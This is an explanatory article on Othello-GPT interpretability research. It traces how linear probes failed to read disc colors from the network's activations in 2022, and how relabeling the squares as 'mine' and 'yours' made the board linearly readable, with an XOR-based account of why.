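# Othello-GPT's board state: how relabeling the squares turned a nonlinear result into a linear one

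## What is Othello-GPT, and what does it mean to read a board from its activations?

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves. They could recover the contents of the board's squares from the network's internal numbers, but only with a nonlinear method. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, recovered the board from the same network with a simpler, linear method after relabeling the discs as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of "black" and "white".

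The two results are now a standard example in research on what neural networks represent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Othello-GPT as the best-known evidence that a network trained only to predict sequences can form a world model, an internal record of the situation behind the sequence.

### The game

Two players share an 8×8 board and a supply of discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the center, with White on D4 and E5 and Black on D5 and E4. Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* require each move to "outflank" at least one opposing disc. To do this, the player puts a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs, in any direction including the diagonals, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's color. The player then turns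 over every disc in that line. If the new disc outflanks along several lines at once, the player turns over the discs in all of them.

Black has four legal first moves, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If Black plays C4, row 4 has black on C4, white on D4 and black on E4, so the disc on D4 turns black. White can answer at C3, E3 or C5. If White plays C3, the diagonal from C3 to E5 has a black disc between two white ones, so D4 turns white again. The disc on D4 has changed color twice in two moves, though neither player placed a disc there. If White had played E3 instead, the disc on E4 would have flipped and D4 would have stayed black.

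Players alternate moves unless one has no legal move, in which case the opponent moves again. A player who can move must do so. The game ends when neither player can move. It lasts at most 60 moves because four of the 64 squares start occupied.

A move is therefore legal under three conditions, which Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, treat separately: the square is empty, the disc outflanks something, and it is that player's turn. Anyone with a board and a list of the moves so far can check all three. The starting position never varies, each move has exactly one result, and there are no dice or hidden cards. The list does not say who made each move, but alternation supplies that, and because passes happen only when the rules force them, a person replaying the game will discover those too. The two-item list "C4, C3" fixes the contents of all 64 squares. (The reverse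 does not hold, since different lists can lead to the same board.)

It is much easier to tell from the list of moves whether a square is occupied than what color its disc is. A square outside the center is occupied if it appears in the list and empty if it does not, and Li and colleagues point out that this makes occupancy a linear function of the input. A disc's color depends on every later move that flipped it, and each flip depends on the colors of the other discs in the line at the time. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Neel Nanda, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, judges this calculation much harder than the equivalent in chess because one move can recolor discs far away.

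### The network and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, but much smaller. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next. Language models use pieces of words as tokens, while Othello-GPT uses the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each and works with vectors of 512 numbers. Cao and colleagues count 25.3 million adjustable weights.

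The input carries no geometry. Each square is an entry in a table of 60 vectors, which start out random, so nothing tells the network that C4 is next to D4. It receives no board, no rules and no colors. It gets no notice of skipped turns either, as Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found in tests of the released network. (Nanda describes a 61st token for passing, but Garg's account fits the 60-word vocabulary in the original paper.)

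Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT. They trained the first on 80% of the championship games they collected from two online archives (7,605 games from one and 132,921 from the other). They trained the second on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and held back another 3,796,010 for validation. Later researchers have mostly used the second version.

Random play suits the purpose because the next move doesn't depend on strategy. A network that predicts expert moves has to pick up some sense of good play. A random player might make any legal move, so the best prediction spreads the probability over the legal squares and gives none to the rest. The synthetic network can do well only by telling legal squares from illegal ones, and which squares are legal depends on the board.

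On games outside the training set, the synthetic network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. When Garg ran the synthetic network on 1,000 new random games, its top prediction was legal at 58,958 of 58,992 positions.

Memorizing games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had excluded one of Black's four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%. The four openings are rotations and reflections of one another, which would help a human player, but that symmetry is not built into the network.

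Still, legal predictions don't show how the network arrives at them. It might hold something like a board, or it might rely on a large patchwork of correlations between moves. The same question had already come up in chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on up to 200,000 games, with each move written as a starting square and an ending square. This notation let them supply the opening moves of a game plus the starting square of the next move, say "f1", and check whether the network completed it with a square that the piece on f1 could legally reach. After the largest training run, it did so 97.7% of the time for the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% of the time for other movable pieces.

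The chess test relied on the network's predictions and did not examine how the network stored the position. It also has no direct equivalent in Othello, where a move is a single square, so there is no half-move to complete. Li and colleagues, who cite the chess study as a major motivation, instead examined their network's activations.

### Activations and probes

Othello-GPT computes a vector of 512 numbers for each move in a game and updates that vector layer by layer. These numbers are its activations. They vary from game to game, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

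Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at each position as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. It begins as the table entry for the move at that position. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. If x is the vector as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

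x_mid = x + (sum of the outputs of the 8 attention heads)

x_next = x_mid + (output of the MLP)

The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the list, and the design hides later ones from them. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the eighth layer, a final linear step turns the vector into scores for the 60 possible moves.

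By the middle layers, the vector at position 20 can contain information from all of the first 20 moves, and the network uses it to predict the 21st. This makes it a natural place to look for any record of the board after move 20. But the vector is a list of 512 unlabeled numbers, so we can't read a board from it just by looking.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the contents of a square from the network's activation vectors. To build one, a researcher runs the trained network on many games without changing it, saves the vectors, and computes the true boards with an ordinary Othello program. The researcher then fits the probe on some of these examples and tests it on others.

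The simplest version, for one square with three possible labels, is a linear probe:

p = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the activation vector and W is a grid of weights with three rows of 512, one row each for empty, black and white. To score a label, the probe multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in that label's row and adds up the products. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 0.2 for empty, 3.1 for black and 1.0 for white become probabilities of about 5%, 85% and 10%. One square needs 1,536 weights, and a probe for the whole board uses 64 such grids, one per square.

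Each row of W is a direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations, and the score measures how far x extends along it. The probe chooses between black and white by the sign of a single weighted sum, (w_black − w_white)·x. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, with black on one side and white on the other. If no flat boundary separates the two, the probe will make errors however long it is trained.

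A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

The probe computes weighted sums of x, replaces the negative ones with zero (the ReLU step), and classifies from the results. With enough hidden units, its decision boundaries can be curved or broken, and the effect of one feature of the activation can depend on another.

That flexibility makes a good score harder to interpret. The moves determine the board, so a probe that could extract the moves from the activations and then work out the flips would score perfectly even if the network had no record of the board. Nanda gives the extreme case of a probe that is itself a powerful model and computes the position from scratch. A probe with one hidden layer is far weaker, but it is fair to ask how much of the computation it does. A linear probe can do little more than take a weighted sum of the activations.

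### Why linear readability matters

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Nanda and colleagues trace it to 2013 work on word vectors. In those vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman", as if gender were a fixed step in one direction.

The transformer's architecture gives a reason to expect concepts to be stored as directions. Apart from a rescaling step, every layer begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream, so later layers can use a concept stored as a direction immediately, without the further computation that a nonlinearly stored concept would need.

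For researchers the attraction is partly practical. The residual stream is a sum, so a linear score splits into parts:

w·x = w·(initial vector) + w·(first component's output) + w·(second component's output) + …

A researcher who has found a direction w for "D4 is empty" can therefore measure how much each attention head and each MLP contributed to that reading, and trace where the network computed it. Editing is also simple in principle, because the researcher can add a multiple of w to x and check whether the predicted moves change to match. Both the breakdown and the edit are less direct with a nonlinear probe.

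Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the version. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and several are now known, including the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. The weak form, as Lee and colleagues complain, is so loose that hardly any result could count against it.

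A successful linear probe shows only that a flat boundary separates the classes, which is less than the hypothesis claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee a consistent direction along which a researcher can change the concept, and that testing for one requires intervening on the network.

In 2022 most of these counterexamples were still to come, and Othello-GPT looked like a serious one. The transformer seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, and editing that representation changed its predictions. Nanda thought a truly nonlinear representation would be "a big deal" and a reason to be more pessimistic about reverse-engineering networks at all.

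## What did the first probes find in 2022, and why did the board look nonlinear?

Some researchers had argued that a language model trained to guess the next word can learn only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no model of whatever produced the words. Early experiments hinted that such networks might do more, and Li and colleagues built Othello-GPT to test the claim. Othello makes a better test than ordinary language because its full state is only a board, while nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a paragraph.

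Kenneth Li, the lead author, explained the idea with a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an essay from 2023 for general readers. Two friends play Othello near an open window and call out their moves. A crow outside, which cannot see the board, starts calling out moves of its own, and nearly all of them are legal. The players can't tell how the crow does it until one of them finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, in a grid that matches their last game. (Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the study, supplied the crow.)

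Othello-GPT's legal moves, like the crow's, could have come from memorization. The copy trained without any games opening with C4 still succeeded on those games, which rules out a stored list of games. It does not quite rule out stored positions, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and some positions from the C4 games also turn up in games with other openings. Li and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but answer that a network that recognized the same position behind different sequences would already have some record of the board.

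The championship network's higher error rate puzzled some readers. *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a blog post from January 2023, suggested that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. The post's author later withdrew this explanation and thought the amount of data was a more likely cause. The synthetic network had trained on nearly 180 times as many games as the championship network.

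### How the probes worked

To look for a representation of the board inside the network, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to label it empty, black or white. They trained both linear probes and probes with a hidden layer on each of the network's eight layers. They repeated this for the networks trained on synthetic and championship games, and for an untrained network with random weights. They used a random four-fifths of the examples to train the probes and the rest to measure error rates.

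*Emergent World Representations* describes splitting the probe data into training and test sets by individual example, not by whole game. Two neighboring positions from one game could therefore end up in different sets, which might inflate a flexible probe's accuracy. Probes of the untrained network had the same advantage, so they provide a check on this.

Probes on an untrained network are a better baseline than always guessing "empty." That guess is wrong on 52.95% of squares, because slightly more than half the squares hold discs over a whole game. Probes on an untrained network do much better, since even random weights pass on some information about earlier moves. The useful comparison is how much the error falls after training the network.

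### The error rates

The table gives the percentage of squares that each set of probes got wrong in the study by Li and colleagues.

| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
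| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

On the synthetic network, the best linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, or about 13 of the 64 on a board. The best nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong, or about one per board.

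The best linear probes had an error rate of 20.4%, but most of their success could come from identifying occupied squares alone. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the color at random would be wrong on half of the 52.95% of squares that hold discs, or 26.5% of the whole board. The linear probes on the untrained network did about as well, and training the network lowered their error rates by only five to seven percentage points. If all the errors were errors of color, the best linear probes chose the right color for about 61% of discs, compared with about 97% for the best nonlinear probes.

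The linear probes' error hardly changes with depth, rising slightly after the third layer. The nonlinear probes' error falls at every layer up to the seventh, as one would expect if the network computed the board in stages, then rises at the eighth, where the network has to produce its move.

Chance does not explain the gap. Li and colleagues repeated the probe experiments 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 percentage points. A bad starting point is also unlikely to have made the linear probes less accurate, because fitting a linear classifier of this kind is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in an inferior local solution.

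Comparing trained and untrained networks helps test whether the nonlinear probes could have worked out the board themselves. Adding a hidden layer to the probe lowered the error by only one to three points on the untrained network's activations, but by 10 to 21 points on the synthetic network's. A hidden layer that could turn any trace of the moves into a board should have helped substantially in both cases, so training must have put something into the activations that lets a small probe recover the board. The comparison doesn't show whether that is the board itself or other features from which the probe's hidden layer computes the board.

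Accuracy rose when Li and colleagues added hidden units to the probes. They also sorted the squares by how many moves had passed since their contents last changed. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had stayed the same for some time, and worse on squares that had changed just now or very long ago. They took this to mean that the network is slow to register a change and later begins to lose it.

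They also looked for the shape of the board in the probes themselves. They treated the weights of each square's probe as a vector, projected the 64 vectors into three dimensions, and drew lines between neighboring squares. The result was a jumbled grid for the untrained network, but in The Gradient, Li compares the trained network's result to a cloth draped over a ball. The paper more cautiously suggests that the pattern may reflect correlations between the contents of neighboring squares.

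### From a failed probe to a nonlinear board

Li and colleagues described the gap between linear and nonlinear probes more strongly in some parts of their paper than in others. After the linear results, they wrote that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form". In the conclusion, they wrote that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way", and in the abstract they simply called it nonlinear. In their list of contributions, they stayed closer to the data, claiming only that nonlinear probes are superior in this context.

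The researchers also used the nonlinear probe to help edit the network's activations. The predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, which suggested that the probe had found something the network uses. Their main question was whether the network represents the board at all, so the form of the representation was secondary. Li's essay in The Gradient leaves out the linear probes and compares the nonlinear probes' error on the untrained network, 26.2%, with their 1.7% error on the trained one.

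*Large language models learn to represent the world* infers from the linear probes' failure that the network does not simply have an "E3 neuron" whose value gives the contents of the square E3. This inference is fair, at least for color, because a linear probe can put all its weight on a single neuron, so it would have found one whose value separated black from white.

The same post raises a doubt about whether the probes had found a board at all. The legal moves reveal a good deal about a position, so any network that predicts them must contain enough information to partly reconstruct the board. The probes may have simply worked backward from the moves. The error rates give some evidence against this. Othello-GPT computes its predictions from the last layer's vector by a linear step, so the legal moves should be easiest to recover there, yet the nonlinear probes did worse on the last layer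 than on any of the four before it. The post proposes a more direct test, which is to check whether the probes do better in positions where the legal moves nearly determine the board.

The linear probes' failure also looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, but two explanations fitted the probe scores. Either the network stored the board nonlinearly, or it stored simpler features linearly and the probe's hidden layer combined them into black and white. Nanda leaned toward the second explanation but thought the successful edits were moderate evidence for the first. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had gone on record predicting the second before anyone knew the answer, while Wattenberg expected the first.

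The 2022 probes could not distinguish between them. They measured how well two kinds of classifier recover color labels from the activations, and later work got similar results. Nanda and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on the same network and reported accuracies of at most 75.0% for the linear probes and up to 98.7% for the nonlinear ones. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained a new network of the same design for *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), and their linear probes for color were between 74.9% and 75.8% accurate at every layer. The best linear score in each paper is four or five points below the 2022 best of 79.6%, and neither paper explains the difference. Both scores are barely above the 73.5% that the coin-tossing probe would get.

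Nanda and colleagues report a lower baseline for linear probes on an untrained network, with an accuracy of only 34% to 37%, compared with 71% to 73% in the 2022 study. Always answering "empty" would be right about 47% of the time, so a trained probe should not score as low as 34%. The difference probably comes from how they set up the baseline, and it does not affect the gap between linear and nonlinear probes on the trained network.

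To conclude from these measurements that the network represents the board nonlinearly, one must also assume that it records each disc as black or white. Most people picture the board that way, as Hazineh and colleagues remark, but the 2022 study could not test this assumption because all its probes used color labels.

Later accounts often blur the distinction. Even Hazineh and colleagues, who argue for a linear representation, say the earlier work demonstrated a nonlinear encoding. Nanda and colleagues more carefully use the word "claim" for that result. In 2026, Lee and colleagues wrote that a reader "might naively" take the poor color score as evidence of nonlinearity.

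Wattenberg, who had expected a nonlinear representation, later joined Nanda and colleagues and contributed an analogy to their paper. Suppose a network that models physics contains a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. A researcher who looks for distance will call the encoding nonlinear, but one who starts from Newton's law of gravitation, where force depends on squared distance, will look for that quantity and find that the same neuron encodes it linearly.

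## How did relabeling the squares make the board linearly readable?

Nanda found the answer in March 2023, in about 20 hours of work. He thought that anyone who really understands a network's internals should be able to read and change them with simpler tools than nonlinear probes and edits by gradient descent. He already suspected that the network stored simpler features as directions, but he did not yet know what those features were.

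### A neuron that fired on every other move

Nanda began with two lists of 30 moves that differed only in the last move. The square C0 was a legal next move after the first list but not after the second. He numbers squares and layers from zero, so C0 is on the edge of the board. He ran the network on both lists, then copied the activations of single neurons from the first run into the second to see which would restore the high score for C0. Copying neuron 1393 in layer 5 recovered about 75% of the difference in score.

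He then looked at the positions where this neuron was most active. Two squares stood out, D1 and E2, which are the next two squares after C0 on the diagonal. When it was Black's turn, D1 was white and E2 was black, and when it was White's turn, the colors were reversed.

In both cases, D1 holds the opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc of the player about to move. If C0 is empty, that player can move there and outflank the disc on D1. The neuron was detecting one of the arrangements that make C0 a legal move, whichever player's turn it was.

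The rules of Othello treat the two players alike, so if every disc changes color, Black's legal moves become White's. A network that tracked colors would need separate checks for Black and White, while one that tracked which discs belonged to the player about to move could use the same checks for both. Nanda found a few other neurons with the same pattern. He had also seen attention heads that attended only to every other move, without realizing why that mattered. He now suspected that linear probes had failed because the network recorded whose disc was on a square rather than the disc's color.

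### Separate probes for Black's turns and White's turns

Nanda's first test of this idea kept the color labels. When Black is to move, "black" and "mine" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for color should work if it sees only positions with Black to move. He trained one probe on those positions (which he calls odd moves), another on positions with White to move (even moves), and a third on both.

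All three probes used vectors from layer 6, the seventh of the eight layers. Nanda trained them on four million random games, though he thought far fewer would have been enough. He left out the first five and last five positions of each game because the network behaved oddly there. For example, the vector at the first move is about 20 times as long as the others. Leaving out these positions made his task somewhat easier than the 2022 one, which he believed covered whole games.

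The odd-move and even-move probes were both nearly perfect. Nanda scored them on 100 games, or about 5,000 positions.

He then compared the directions that the two probes had learned. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the three rows of weights for a square reduce to two directions that matter. One separates empty squares from occupied ones. The other, w_black − w_white, separates the two colors, and it came out nearly opposite in the two probes:

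(w_black − w_white) on odd moves ≈ −(w_black − w_white) on even moves

A direction that indicated a black disc on Black's turn therefore indicated a white disc on White's turn. The odd-move probe worked fairly well on White's turns without retraining once Nanda swapped "black" and "white" in its output, although it was less accurate in the corners. A linear probe trained on all moves has only one such direction for each square, so it can't fit both Black's and White's turns.

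This experiment already weakened the case that the model represents the board nonlinearly, because a linear probe could read the colors once you knew whose turn it was.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda later thought it would have been cleaner to train a single probe on all moves and change the labels. Nanda and colleagues did this in their paper, for which Andrew Lee ran the experiments. They labeled each square relative to the player whose move the network is about to predict. A square is "mine" if it holds that player's disc, "yours" if it holds the opponent's, and "empty" otherwise.

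Papers often state the relabeling as a rule about odd and even moves. Black plays the odd-numbered moves, so black discs are "mine" when the next move is odd and "yours" when it is even. The rule fails when a player has to pass, because every disc then gets the wrong label until someone passes again. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, therefore relabeled each board according to whose turn it actually was. Cao and colleagues also replayed each game to find out whose turn it was.

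The opening from the rules section, in which Black plays C4 and White answers at C3, shows how the labels work. The table gives the board before and after White's move.

| Square | Color before C3 | Label before C3 (White to move) | Color after C3 | Label after C3 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | empty | empty | white | yours |
| C4 | black | yours | black | mine |
| D4 | black | yours | white | yours |
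| E4 | black | yours | black | mine |
| D5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| E5 | white | mine | white | yours |

Only the disc on D4 changes color. It was black when White was to move and is white now that Black is to move, so its relative label is "opponent" both times. The other four discs already on the board keep their color, so their relative labels change.

Whenever the turn passes, every disc already on the board that kept its color switches between "mine" and "yours." The new disc and the discs it turns over belong to the player who just moved, so they are "yours" for the next player. To study single flips, Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 positions, between moves 10 and 34, in which the next move turned over exactly one disc. On average, about 25 other discs kept their color and so changed label.

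Othello-GPT computes a separate vector for each move, so it never has to relabel an earlier board when the labels switch. A program that stored one board and updated it after each move would have to relabel it often.

### Accuracy with the new labels

Nanda and colleagues used the synthetic network that Li and colleagues had released. They trained a linear probe at each layer on 3.5 million games, using relative labels, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 training samples. They tested the probes on 1,000 other games. The table shows the percentage of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly, using the paper's layer numbers.

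| Layer | Linear, color labels | Nonlinear, color labels | Linear, relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The best linear probe trained on color labels got an average of 16 of the 64 squares wrong per board. With relative labels, the best linear probe made about one mistake every four boards. The network, its activations and the form of the probe were the same in both cases, and only the labels differed.

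The last column probably starts one layer later than the other two. Before the first layer, the vector reflects only the latest move and its place in the list. The color probes score about as expected from so little information, since always guessing each square's most common contents at that point in the game would be right 61.8% of the time. But the relative probe could hardly reach 90.9% with the same information. In a separate test before the first layer, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. Even if the last column is moved down a row, linear probes with relative labels still beat nonlinear probes with color labels at every layer where both have a score.

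Nanda and colleagues say that their result adds to the 2022 work and does not contradict it. The result undermines the assumption that the network sorts discs by color, and they treat this as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions."

### Are the relative labels just easier to predict?

Nanda got the idea for the new labels from a neuron before training any probe to test it. That order matters because a researcher who kept changing the labels after a probe failed could eventually find some that a linear probe can predict. A more serious worry is that relative labels might be easier to guess from the list of moves, regardless of what the network does with those moves.

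Garg built a baseline that uses the list of moves but never flips a disc. For each square, it records only whether anyone has played there, which player did and how many moves ago. It got 80% of the color labels and 81% of the relative labels right, so the two sets of labels are about equally easy to guess without working out the flips.

He then trained linear and nonlinear probes on the released network with both sets of labels, using the same games and training procedure.

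| Labels | Baseline without flips | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Relative | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe did worse than the baseline with color labels, so its score is no evidence that it captured anything about flips. With relative labels, it closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, so it must have captured the effects of flips.

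The hidden layer gave the nonlinear probe no advantage over a linear probe on relative labels. It helped a lot on color labels, but the nonlinear probe still scored well below the 98.7% that Nanda and colleagues reported. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and treats his scores as lower bounds. A linear probe trained on the same small sample still read the relative labels almost perfectly.

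### Replications

Later measurements on the released network agree closely. Cao and colleagues tested linear probes on 1,000 games, and the probes got between 99.4% and 99.5% of the relative labels right at each of the last three layers. They divided the data by whole games, which the 2022 study apparently did not do. They left out only the first position of each game, so Nanda's decision to skip the opening and closing moves can't account for the near-perfect scores.

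*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board. The researchers first trained linear probes that were 99.4% accurate. For each square, they then removed from the activations the two directions its probe used, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, which is what guessing would give if the score counts the three labels equally (otherwise, always answering "empty" would do better). This suggests that the original probes had found the only linear record of each square's contents.

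Researchers usually train a probe's directions for each square separately, so a high score doesn't show whether the directions for different squares have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested this with a probe whose parts are shared across the board. Its score for label c on square s is:

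score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here B is a 52-by-2 grid of numbers that the probe computes linearly from the activation vector. Each square has its own list of 52 numbers, r_s, and each label has a pair of numbers, f_c, shared by all squares. This probe has 57.5% as many weights as the ordinary set of linear probes, but it reached the same 99% accuracy.

The label part needed at least two numbers. The researchers examined the three pairs and found that one direction separated empty from occupied squares and the other separated "mine" from "yours." The same distinction between the players' discs therefore works on all 64 squares.

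All of these tests used the same trained network, so they can't show whether another training run would produce a network that represents the board the same way. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network on random games. Their linear probes for relative labels were 90.8% accurate after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% from the sixth onward, which nearly matches the results of Nanda and colleagues. Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with as few as one layer, and first-layer probes were about equally accurate in shallow and deep networks.

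The relative labels also work on a smaller board. The blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a network for 6×6 Othello, trained on two million random games without passes. Linear probes on this network were more than 98% accurate. They identified the opponent's discs about five percentage points more accurately than those of the player to move. The post suggests that this is because the latest move reveals some of the "yours" labels. As in the worked example above, the disc just placed and the discs it turned over always belong to the opponent of the player to move.

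Baldwin trained another network on five million games and found that linear probes for relative labels were more than 97% accurate in each of its last four layers. He also trained a linear probe to predict which color would move next. Counting moves isn't enough to predict this, because players sometimes have to pass, but the probe was more than 99% accurate. Linear probes could therefore read from Baldwin's network both which color was about to move and whether a disc belonged to that player, which together determine the disc's color.

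## Why does a linear probe fail on one labeling and succeed on the other?

A linear probe can recover whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, and which player that is, but not the disc's color, which depends on both. If each of these two facts is coded as +1 or −1, the color is their product, and a linear probe computes only weighted sums of the model's activations.

### Color as a product

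Take one occupied square. Let m = +1 if its disc is "mine" and m = −1 if it is "yours". Let p = +1 when Black is to move and p = −1 when White is. If c = +1 stands for a black disc and c = −1 for a white one, then

c = m · p

Whether a disc is white is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two statements, "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move". The disc is white if exactly one of them is true, and black if both or neither are true.

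That leaves four possible cases. With m running across and p running up, they are the corners of a square:

| | Yours (m = −1) | Mine (m = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Black to move (p = +1)** | white | black |
| **White to move (p = −1)** | black | white |

The two black corners are at opposite ends of one diagonal of the square, and the two white corners are at opposite ends of the other. A linear probe can separate the colors only if a straight line puts both black corners on one side and both white corners on the other. No such line exists, because the diagonals cross in the middle of the square, and that point would have to be on both sides of the line.

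The algebra is just as short. Suppose some numbers a, b and d made the score a·m + b·p + d positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores of the two black corners add up to

(a + b + d) + (−a − b + d) = 2d

so d must be positive. The scores of the two white corners add up to

(a − b + d) + (−a + b + d) = 2d

so d must be negative. No number is both.

An activation vector has 512 numbers instead of two, but this does not help by itself. Suppose the network stores the owner along a direction u and the turn along a direction v, so that the activation is

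x = m·u + p·v + r

where r is everything else. A linear probe with weights w computes

w·x = m(w·u) + p(w·v) + w·r

For any fixed r, this is the same score as before, with a = w·u, b = w·v and d = w·r. The extra dimensions can help only if r carries information about the product m·p.

Nanda calls the mixture of both players' turns "a pathological example for linear probes", but the difficulty disappears when p is constant. On Black's turns c = m, so a probe for color should find the direction u. On White's turns c = −m, so it should find −u. This explains why Nanda's odd-move and even-move probes learned nearly opposite directions. Both probes would have found the same direction if the network had stored color directly, and neither should have worked if it had stored the board in an irreducibly nonlinear way.

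### Why training does not find the best line

A line can separate at most three of the four cases correctly. For example, one rule classifies a disc as black only if m + p − 1 is positive, which happens only when the disc is "mine" and Black is to move. This rule is wrong only for black discs on White's turns, so it is right 75% of the time if the four cases are equally common.

A linear probe trained in the usual way will not find this rule. Li and colleagues and Nanda both trained their probes to minimize cross-entropy, which makes a linear probe a form of logistic regression. For the two colors, logistic regression turns a score s into a probability of black,

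P(black) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = a·m + b·p + d

and charges the probe −log of the probability it gave to the correct color. The charge for a confident mistake is large and keeps growing with confidence.

Start with all three weights at zero, so that the probe gives each color a probability of one half. Whether a small change to a weight would reduce the loss depends on an average over the four cases:

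- for a, the average of c·m, which equals p and averages to zero
- for b, the average of c·p, which equals m and averages to zero
- for d, the average of c, which is also zero

The best logistic regression for this problem ignores its input and gives every disc even odds. No small change to it lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, no larger change does either. It is also the only optimum.

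The three-out-of-four rule has a higher average loss than predicting even odds because it misses the fourth case so badly. Its score is +1 or −1 for the three cases it gets right but −3 for the one it gets wrong. Its average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.69 for even odds (using natural logarithms). Shrinking the scores toward zero brings the loss closer to 0.69 but never below it.

So the failure of linear probes on color has two parts. The geometry rules out a perfect score, and the training objective then gives up most of what the geometry allows. A probe fitted to maximize accuracy directly could in principle get three-quarters of the discs right. (The 75% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report for linear color probes is a coincidence. It counts empty squares too, and those are easy.)

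### Two hidden units are enough

A nonlinear probe can compute the product with only two hidden units:

m · p = ReLU(m + p) + ReLU(−m − p) − 1

If m and p are both +1, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, and the result is 1. If both are −1, the two outputs are swapped and the result is again 1. If m and p differ, both units give 0 and the result is −1. The formula also covers empty squares if we set m = 0, since one unit then gives 1, the other gives 0 and the result is 0.

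One hidden unit would not be enough. Its output either stays at zero or rises with a single weighted sum, so a threshold on that output draws one straight line.

Nanda guessed that the 2022 nonlinear probes extracted two features, "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour", and took their exclusive-or. He considered taking one of the released probes apart to see how it worked, but it "seemed like a pain" and he went on to other experiments. His guess would also explain why the nonlinear probes did slightly worse on color than linear probes did on relative labels, since the nonlinear probes would have had to combine two imperfect readings.

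The construction also limits what we can conclude from a successful nonlinear probe. The 2022 comparison with an untrained network was good evidence that the probes weren't computing the flips themselves, but it could not rule out that they were performing a step as small as multiplying two signs.

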